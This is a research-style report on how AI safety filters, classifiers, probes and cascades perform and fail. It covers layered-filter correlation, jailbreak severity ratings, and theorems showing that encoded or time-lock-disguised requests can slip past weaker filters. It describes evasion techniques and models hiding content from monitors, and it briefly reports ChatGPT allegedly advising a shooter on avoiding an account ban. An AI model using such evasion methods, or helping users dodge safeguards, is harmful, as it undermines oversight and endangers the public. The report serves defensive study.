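Secrecy probably slows attackers down. OpenAI gave its outside testers live verdicts from its classifiers because this let them search for weaknesses "far more systematically" than a normal user could. But the company did not run the same test with people who lacked the verdicts, so nobody knows how many hours secrecy adds to an attack. In the plagiarism studies it made little difference, because versions of Mossad that never consulted MOSS disguised programs almost as well as the version that did.

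Secretly weakening an answer works best against people who can't judge its quality. An expert may notice that the answer is poor and treat it as a refusal, but a novice may act on it. This helps stop a novice who is planning an attack, but harms one whose legitimate request was flagged by mistake. Once users know that a company does this, they also have reason to doubt its model's ordinary answers. A company could argue that the practice is justified for rare but catastrophic misuse despite these drawbacks. The practice is much harder to justify for programming, where false positives are common and people depend on the code.

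Companies can keep some details of a filter secret without deceiving anyone about the answer. OpenAI tells users about a block but does not disclose the details of its policy or the checking model's reasoning. Anthropic has published a long list of the cybersecurity tasks that its classifiers are and are not meant to block. Attackers can read the list, but they could have worked out much of it by trying requests, and security professionals need to know which tasks the model will do.

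Providers can also watch for the probing itself. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly approach its limits, and may then restrict or ban them. It also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. An attacker can still see each block, but every failed attempt now risks restrictions or a ban. This works less well against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts, and security researchers can face the same penalties if their legitimate work keeps setting off the filter.

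### Rating jailbreaks by severity

Governments and companies had no agreed way to decide how much the Amazon report mattered, and they don't agree on what counts as a jailbreak. In a separate case in June, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher's post didn't show a jailbreak. The researcher had got the model to continue after it refused, but the company's classifiers are separate from the model and still worked.

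In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores.

| What the score measures | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds experts up |
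| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Adding the scores gives a minimum level. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the technique becomes more serious when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

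Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate as CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon technique would probably also be rated CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The US government had treated the technique as grounds for an export order. A shared scale might have prevented that, but only if the government accepted the comparison with other models. A developer can bias that comparison in its own favour more easily than any other part of the rating, so an outside body such as CAISI could make it instead.

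Severity ratings also don't measure how good a filter is. As other companies release stronger models, the same jailbreak gives an attacker less of an advantage, so its rating falls even if the filter has not improved. A rating can also rise overnight when someone publishes a jailbreak that its finder had kept secret, even though neither the filter nor the jailbreak has changed.

The scale is still a draft and covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Poireault notes that Anthropic and its partners also want to agree on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's outside testers can currently report an attack as universal if it works on several examples, while the 27 and 100 hours in Anthropic's tests are for attacks that worked on all eight questions. Until companies use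 the same definition, nobody can fairly compare the hours it takes to break their filters.

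## Do several filters together leak less than one?

Skilled attackers usually get past a single filter eventually, so companies often use several. Suppose two filters read every output, either one can block it, and each misses 10 percent of forbidden outputs. If their misses are independent, the second filter misses 10 percent of the forbidden outputs that the first let through, so the pair misses 1 percent. If both miss the same outputs, the pair misses 10 percent, as many as one filter alone.

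Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. To calculate where, write 1 when a filter misses a forbidden output and 0 when it catches it. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of these two numbers, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

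joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two filters that each miss 10 percent, this is 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent.

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore cancels half of the benefit that independent filters would bring.

Adding filters can reduce leaks, but it can also increase false positives. If each of two filters wrongly flags 0.05 percent of permitted outputs and either may block, the pair blocks between 0.05 and 0.1 percent, depending on how often they flag the same ones. Ten such filters with independent errors would block about 0.5 percent. Shared errors help here, because a harmless answer that two filters both flag counts as only one false positive.

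A company could instead block an output only when both filters flag it. That reduces false positives, but a harmful output gets through if either filter misses it. If each filter independently missed 10 percent of the outputs it should block, the pair would miss 19 percent.

### Rules and judges

Stacking several protections, known as *defence in depth*, is standard advice in computer security. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

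Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether several checks on an AI agent leak less than one. The checks run on an action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
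|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 for the two judges. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The survey *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also notes that models from different providers make correlated errors. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, so correlated errors don't prove that the models share a particular blind spot. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the overlap, depending on the method.

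Improving one filter doesn't necessarily improve a combination that includes it. Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the list, which lowered the list's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent (counting requests for human review as misses). A group of three judges had already caught all the actions that the list newly caught, so the extra patterns didn't improve the combination.

The pattern list's good result also has limits. The list missed 53 percent of the harmful actions in a test set about cloud systems and other areas that its developers had not written rules for. On another team's test set, its misses were only about halfway to being independent of the judges' misses. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks, and one who knows the patterns can avoid them.

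### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested attacks that did adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and ran a program that searched for prompts that would get the model to answer 100 forbidden requests. The search took into account which safeguard was in use. The table gives the share of 300 attempts that succeeded against each safeguard on its own.

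| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activity at an early stage of processing | 75% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual strings of characters | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activity halfway through | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% |
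| Perturbation aggregator | Scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the answers | 65% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate model of 8 billion parameters | 3% |

Only the guard model helped much, and how much it helped depended on the attack. In another test, a language model rewrote each request after reading the target's replies. The guard barely reduced this attack's success rate, from 22 percent with no safeguard to 19 percent. The attack made a median of only 24 tries per request, compared with 720 for the search program.

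### Three ways to measure shared failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failures in three ways, which gave quite different answers.

They first attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the same requests got through. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so correlations this high can arise without shared weaknesses in the safeguards. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, and controlling for this removed 71 percent of the average correlation.

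Next, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of them. Two other safeguards blocked very few. A high correlation can therefore mean that two filters block nothing, so the researchers recommend including the unprotected model in such tests.

Finally, they attacked the safeguards in combination. Attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time against the six weaker ones together. The best of the six alone had allowed 65 percent, so the other five helped somewhat. But only 47 percent of requests had got past all six in the separate tests, so those tests overstated the combination's protection. Multiplying the six success rates would have given 14 percent. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. Adding all six to the guard model changed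 attack success from 3 to 2 percent, too small a difference to be meaningful.

The full set of safeguards affected harmless requests far more, refusing 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. For 60 of those 83, at least one safeguard had also refused the prompt when tested alone. No safeguard had refused the other 23 alone. These extra refusals can happen because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the others judge. The simple formulas at the start of this section assume that filters don't change the text.

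These exact figures would not apply to a current commercial system, because Vicuna is old and the likelihood filter and both probes were useless against this attack. On Llama 2, which refuses more on its own, the six weaker safeguards together again let through more than the separate tests had suggested (6.3 percent instead of 1.3).

### When the grader refuses

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether each answer was harmful. It refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, most of them from successful attacks. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each of the weaker safeguards. It would not have changed the guard model's 3 percent rate, because the grader refused none of the answers in that test.

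The researchers gave the 240 answers to a second model, which judged 167 of them harmful. One researcher labelled 197 of the refused answers without knowing the verdicts, and agreed with the second model on 77 percent. In a wider sample, the same researcher found more harmful answers than the graders did, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

### A probe and a classifier

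Anthropic's current system combines an external classifier, which reads the text, with a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activity. If the model replaces a chemical's name with an innocent word, the text looks harmless, but the model may still have to represent the real chemical internally to give a useful answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores these checks gave recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the second pair needed more compute. Every combination flagged the same share of ordinary conversations, so the improvement did not come from blocking more harmless ones.

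This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it doesn't measure whether the filters tend to miss the same attacks. Two filters' scores can correlate strongly even if the few attacks that fall below the threshold are different for each filter. The set of attacks was also fixed.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a reason for caution about this claim, because their middle-layer probe blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the search program had designed to evade it. However, the program could test every candidate prompt against the probe, which Anthropic's customers can't do, and the probe was simpler than Anthropic's.

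Anthropic averages the two checks' scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, instead of letting either check block an answer alone. Suppose positive scores mean "harmful" and the threshold is zero. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier −1, the average is +1.2 and the system blocks the answer. If the probe gives +1 and the classifier −3, the average is −0.8 and the answer goes through. A rule that let either check block would have stopped both answers, so averaging can avoid some false positives while still acting on a strong warning from one check.

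### The cascade

Running the classifier on every conversation would be expensive, so Anthropic arranges the checks as a cascade:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a fairly low threshold, the answer continues.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange too.
4. The system averages the two scores and decides whether to block.

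The system escalated about 5.5 percent of real traffic and flagged 0.05 percent, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The table compares how much computation the four systems tested by Cunningham and colleagues use, with the oldest design set at 100.

| System | Traffic read by the larger classifier | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters | – | 100 |
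| Single exchange classifier | all | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | about 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5 |

In the third system, the small classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the cost because it read everything. Replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing lowers the total cost to about 6.4, and cutting the larger classifier's share of traffic from 10 to 5.5 percent lowers it further to 3.5. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for its 2025 system.

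A cascade saves money, but the second stage can't catch anything that the first doesn't pass on. If the first-stage probe fails to escalate 2 percent of harmful exchanges, and the second stage misses 5 percent of those it receives, the cascade misses 6.9 percent overall. The probe's threshold for escalation therefore has to be low.

Google uses probes in Gemini as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that checks prompts for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and leaves the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to a prompted language model. The cascade made fewer errors than that language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. When another model had rewritten the attacks as natural-looking stories, the probe missed 42 percent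 of them and the language model missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Bans, identity checks, rate limits and reviewers

Companies can also use information that isn't in the conversation, such as who owns the account and how often it has set off the filter. This could catch people whose individual requests look harmless. But many bans begin with a flag from the filter, so the company may never notice an attacker who doesn't set it off. The evidence on all of these measures is mostly individual cases, with no miss rates or false positive rates.

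**Account bans** are easy to get around for anyone who can open another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, and trained their own models on its answers. Anthropic eventually detected the campaigns, but its bans and regional restrictions had not prevented them. Individuals can also return after a ban. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave tips on avoiding another account ban to the person who carried out a school shooting in Canada that February.

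**Identity checks** would make new accounts harder to get. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it describes as common weak points. It gives no figures for how many fraudulent accounts these checks would stop or how many honest users they would turn away.

**Rate limits** restrict how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 21 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts and is almost certain to in 720. Against the unprotected model, Alotaibi and Ahmed's 24-attempt attack succeeded 22 percent of the time and their 720-attempt attack 74 percent, but the attacks also used different methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a rate limit. A limit per account does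 little against someone with thousands of accounts.

**Human review** depends on having enough reviewers and on what happens after they find something. If the 10 million requests in the earlier example all arrived in one day, reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours, a full eight-hour day for over 50 people. In Yang's study, one judge often referred actions for human review instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8 percent if they didn't, so most of its apparent advantage depends on having a reviewer.

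Reviewers may also lack the authority to act. Lawsuits over the Canadian shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the shooter (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the failure came after detection, and a more accurate filter would not have prevented it.

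## Is there a limit that no filter can cross?

None of the filters described so far catches everything without also blocking something harmless. Several proofs show that some of these errors are unavoidable, because no detector can do certain tasks perfectly. The oldest of these proofs is about computer programs and applies directly to clone detection.

### Why no clone detector is perfect

Suppose somebody has written a detector of Type 4 clones, `is_clone`, that always gives an answer and is always right about whether two programs do the same job. Anyone could then write the following program, in which `total` is the function that adds up a list of prices:

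```
def contrary(prices):
    if is_clone(contrary, total):
        return total(prices) + 1
    return total(prices)
```

If the detector classes `contrary` as a clone of `total`, `contrary` returns a different sum, so it isn't a clone. If the detector doesn't, `contrary` returns what `total` returns, so it is a clone. The detector is wrong either way, so no such detector can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1951. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. Properties of the code itself, such as whether it contains a loop, can still be easy to check.

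The theorem allows a detector to be right about nearly every program that people write. A detector can also avoid misses completely by flagging every pair of programs that it can't prove different, but it will then have false positives.

Rice's theorem also assumes programs that can run for any length of time on inputs of any size. If both are limited, a detector could in principle compare two programs on every possible input, but this is rarely practical. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years.

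### Perfect disguise is impossible too

People who disguise programs also face a limit. Ideally, an obfuscated program would still work, but its code would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) calls this a "virtual black box" and proves that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

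Their proof uses two small programs. A lock program returns a secret reply if its input is a secret key, and otherwise returns 0. A tester program takes another program as its input, runs it on the secret key and returns 1 if that program returns the secret reply.

Someone who can only run the lock almost certainly won't guess the key, so they can't distinguish the lock from a program that always returns 0. But someone who has the lock's code, however scrambled, can give it to the tester, which returns 1. They can therefore learn something from the code that they couldn't learn by running the lock. Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into one, and extend the result to obfuscators that have unlimited computing time or make occasional mistakes.

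This doesn't help detectors much. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and their proof leaves room for weaker kinds of obfuscation. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs one of these. It guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original. In practice, a disguise can be much cruder, as when Mossad hid copied code from MOSS just by breaking up the matches.

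### Codes that the filter doesn't know

AI models can write programs, so Rice's theorem also applies to filters that must decide whether a program is malicious. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make this point in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They concede that the theorem does not strictly cover outputs of limited length, so they add a proof for that case.

They assume that if a text is forbidden, a coded version of it is also forbidden for any reader who can decode it. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible code and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows. For example, two people might have agreed that "The roses are late this year" stands for a forbidden sentence, and they could have picked any other harmless sentence instead. Since any text might be a coded version of a forbidden one, a filter that must catch every forbidden text has to block everything. The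 only other policy consistent with the assumptions is to allow everything.

The proof is sound, but no company holds its filters to the standard it uses. Real filters block text that is likely to be harmful, not all text that someone could conceivably decode into something harmful. The proof also assumes that the filter checks only the output. If the user explains the code in the prompt, an exchange classifier can use the explanation, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such filters. They still expect these filters to do poorly on complicated instructions, because working out what instructions will do is the kind of problem that Rice's theorem concerns.

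Another assumption is that the model applies the code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues doubted that the models of 2023 could do this reliably without tools for running programs. Newer models are much better at it, but the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested still made Claude Opus 4 considerably less accurate.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them into something harmful. Much malicious software consists of parts with ordinary uses. Ransomware, for example, encrypts files, as some backup software does. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the combination, and making it more accurate wouldn't help, because each piece is harmless.

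Even a model allowed to answer only yes or no could pass on any text, one bit at a time, though very slowly. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 answers. If a filter flagged these exchanges only as often as ordinary traffic, at a rate of 0.05 percent, it would still flag about 12 of them, which might be enough to draw attention to the account.

The user also has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone who asks a model for individual letters and arranges them into a forbidden text must already know the text. Mosaic prompts are therefore most useful to people with some expertise, although a model might also supply part of the plan.

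A provider could prevent such combinations by allowing only prompts and answers it has approved in advance, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and restricting what untrusted ones can do.

### Puzzles that take too long to solve

Filters usually have far less computing power than the models they guard, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can make some harmful prompts undetectable. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A tiny version works like this:

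1. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77.
2. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.
3. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16.

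The maker's shortcut is still fast with primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

The theorem concerns a model, a much faster filter and a source of varied harmless prompts, nearly all of which the filter must let through. The filter's developers may query the model as often as they like during training, but the filter can't read the model's internals.

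An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. Generating ordinary text also requires random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker uses the puzzle and encrypted request as those digits to generate a harmless-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem. The model recovers the digits from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

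The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish these digits from random ones. Telling the harmful prompts from the harmless ones takes a long calculation, so a filter that blocked the harmful ones would have to block the harmless ones too.

### How far the theorem reaches

Ball and colleagues prove only that such a model can exist. An ordinary model asked for a poem would write a poem. They admit that the models in their proofs behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner", but point out that seemingly contrived flaws have led to real attacks before, including the theft of over $60 million in Ethereum cryptocurrency in 2016. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that normal training would produce a model that looks for hidden puzzles.

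Someone could build such a model deliberately. In other versions of the theorem, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and then even a filter with more computing power than the model fails. A company therefore has more reason to worry if it filters a model from a source it doesn't trust than if it trained the model itself.

An ordinary model needs instructions for decoding a disguised request, and a filter may detect those instructions. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an experiment inspired by the theorem, in which researchers got several commercial chatbots to answer disguised requests that the models could decode but their filters could not. The experiment shows that the gap in computing power matters in practice. A company could still close those particular holes by training its filter on the disguises or blocking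 text that the filter can't decode, but this would produce more false positives.

The updated version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of two guard models from 2024. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, and between 66 and 88 percent after the researchers encoded them. ShieldGemma let through 79 percent even without encoding, so most of its failures were not caused by hidden computation.

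The 2026 version concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability", but the theorem supports a weaker claim. If the model runs for t steps, the theorem covers only filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps. It wouldn't rule out a filter that took a billion steps, a thousandth as many as the model. The theorem also doesn't show that a filter as powerful as the model would succeed.

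### Harm that appears only later

In the prompt theorem, the model answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter could still catch the answer. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, in which the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and may have more computing power than the model.

This time the model hides the harmful content in its answer, behind a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter has. A reader with more time can solve the puzzle and recover the content. Unlike the codes in Glukhov and colleagues' proof, this doesn't require the model and the reader to share a secret.

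The proof defines harm so that it depends on the puzzle's solution. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harmful outputs are easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. The theorem therefore has little bearing on plainly written instructions for a weapon, which an expert can recognise by reading. It is more relevant to harm that takes a long time to emerge, such as their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer.

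*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives two more examples: secret messages hidden in ordinary text or images, and security flaws planted in long programs. Both can be provably impossible to detect by inspecting the output. The paper proposes comparing several models instead. One model, chosen at random, writes an answer, and the system calculates how likely each model was to write it. The table shows this for two answers and three models, at least two of which are assumed to be safe.

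| Answer | Probability under model A | Under model B | Under model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 90% |
| Contains a secret message from model A | 0.030 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1% |

The chance of acceptance is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If the system rejects an answer, it tries again, up to a set number of tries, and then refuses to answer. The risk of a harmful answer is at most the number of tries times the average risk of the two safest models. With ten tries and an average risk of one in a million, the limit is one in 100,000. Nobody has to know which models are safe or define what counts as harmful.

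The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answer, which they may not do for long texts. Kalai and colleagues also expect it to work better against hidden behaviour planted in one model than against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

### Does harmful output have a floor?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (July 2026) make a broader claim in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that safety training and a filter with limited access to the model will always leave some harmful output, which they call a harm floor.

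Most safety training makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries and training makes such answers a million times rarer, the model still gives one in every 100 million tries. The theorem proves only that the probability stays above zero, so it might be too small to matter.

Dutt and colleagues then claim that any filter limited to a fixed number of queries to the model leaves at least some minimum rate of harm. This can hold only if the filter must output one of the model's answers, because a filter that refuses everything lets no harm through. One of their supporting theorems, for which they give only a proof sketch, puts the worst-case minimum at roughly d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful outputs is and m is the number of queries. Doubling the number of queries therefore halves this minimum.

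They also ran experiments in which a filter chose the least risky of several answers. The table shows the share of chosen answers that counted as harmful.

| Model | 1 answer to choose from | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

For the largest model, the rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 answers. Dutt and colleagues interpret the slower decline after 16 answers as a floor, but they didn't test more than 64.

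Having only 16 answers to choose from doesn't explain the high rates either. If each answer from the smallest model had an independent 42 percent chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful about one time in a million. More likely, the model gave harmful answers to certain prompts nearly every time, or the filter often chose badly. The filter judged risk mainly by keywords, and so did the researchers' measure of harm. The results show the limits of a crude filter that has to choose an answer, and don't establish a minimum rate of harmful answers for better filters.

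### What the proofs mean for real filters

These proofs show that failures must exist under certain conditions, but not how often real users or attackers would cause them. They are consistent with a filter that misses half of all forbidden outputs or only one in a billion. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limits, and people still find it useful.

Because of these proofs, no company can truthfully promise that a fast filter that reads only text will catch every harmful output from any model it is attached to. The same limit applies to a regulator who can query a model but can't inspect it. Ball and colleagues therefore argue that government auditors need access to the model's internals.

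In a cascade, a disguised attempt that gets past the low-compute first filter never reaches the powerful one. A company could partly make up for this by sending the powerful filter a random sample of all traffic. A 1 percent sample would include only about one in 100 disguised attempts, but that might be enough to discover a new technique that many people were using.

Neither Ball and colleagues' theorems nor Glukhov and colleagues' proof about codes covers filters that read the model's internals. An activation probe can do very little computation itself and still benefit from the model's computing power, because it reads the results of calculations the model has already done. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the model has to recover the hidden request before answering it, so a probe might be able to detect the request at that point.

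However, nobody has proved that a probe would succeed. It would have to detect the request in whatever form the model represents it, and that form may differ from anything in the probe's training examples. Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees for such methods to be hard to establish, and the attacks on probes described earlier had mixed results.

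## What error rates should one expect from an output filter?

Only measurements can show how often filters fail in practice, and few good measurements of safety filters exist. Studies of copied-code detection can fill some of the gaps, but only after their results are adjusted for differences between the two tasks.

### How far the comparison with copied code holds

Unlike a clone detector, an output filter usually has no original to compare a text with, so it should miss more for the same amount of rewriting. The results of Xu and colleagues need only a small adjustment for this, because most of their pairs were separate solutions to the same problem. A filter can, however, catch many harmful answers by their subject alone, which a clone detector cannot do. Few harmless conversations are about nerve agents, for example, although a filter that blocks the subject will block toxicologists too.

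Clone studies are a poor guide to output filters' false positives, because clone detectors compare programs in pairs. Sağlam and Schmid point out that even a class of 50 students produces 1,225 pairs. A classifier checks each output only once, so it has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

Plagiarists can also practise in private, testing disguised programs on their own copy of JPlag without anyone knowing how many versions failed. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the company that runs the filter. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Attacks on a hosted filter should therefore succeed less often than the plagiarism studies suggest, but the difference should be modest, because Mossad worked almost as well without consulting MOSS,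 and attackers can practise on guard models that anyone can download.

The remaining difference is that disguised code must still run, while a disguised answer only has to be understood. In a `for` loop, `continue` skips to the next round but still updates the counter. If someone turns the loop into a `while` loop with the update at the end, `continue` skips the update too, and the program may never stop. Xu and colleagues' software has to check for such problems before each rewrite. A human reader can cope with a missing word or a silly code name, so attackers have more disguises to choose from, which raises the expected miss rate. But a plagiarist can check for damage by running the program, and an attacker has no such test for laboratory instructions.

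Disguising a jailbreak can also weaken it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a defence that compares each prompt with a list of known jailbreaks and then applies a second check. A language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the prompt no longer resembled anything on the list. This worked for 16.1 percent of the prompts. Only 1.4 percent also passed the second check and got a harmful answer, compared with 4.9 percent of the original prompts. Perhaps the synonyms removed some of what had made the jailbreaks work. However, the search stopped as soon as a prompt got past the list. An attacker who kept searching for a version that also produced a useful answer would presumably do better.

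We can check the prediction from clone detection in some cases. On contest code, the ten learned detectors missed 57 to 99 percent of rewritten clones. Anthropic's first classifiers missed only about 5 percent of the fixed jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. This is far lower than the clone results predicted, probably because Anthropic had trained its classifiers on disguised examples. The prediction was closer for Llama Guard 2, which let through 66 to 88 percent of jailbreak prompts in encodings that may not have been in its training data.

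The amount of rewriting also matters. GPT-OSS-20B's F1 on contest code fell by about 2 points when Xu and colleagues applied 11 of their 51 rewrites, and by about 27 points when they applied all of them.

### Expected miss rates

The next table gives rough estimates based on this evidence and the measurements in earlier sections. "Generic rewriting" covers any disguise that wasn't designed to beat the particular filter, including fixed collections of jailbreaks. For the first two cases, the estimate is the share of forbidden outputs that the filter misses. For an adaptive attacker, it is the share of forbidden requests that the attacker gets answered after repeated tries.

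| Filter | Case | Estimate | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No disguise | Under 1% of listed items, all others | Type 1 clones, memorised text | Measured |
| Exact match | Generic rewriting | 45–99% | Near copies of Wikipedia passages, rewritten programs | Inferred from copies |
| Exact match | Adaptive attacker | Nearly 100% | Mossad | Inferred from copies |
| Trained classifier | No disguise | 5–50% | Guard models on public test sets | Measured |
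| Trained classifier | Generic rewriting | 5–90% | Fixed jailbreaks, encoded prompts | Measured, partly on prompts |
| Trained classifier | Adaptive attacker | 20–95% | Attacks on a guard model and on 12 other defences | Partly measured |
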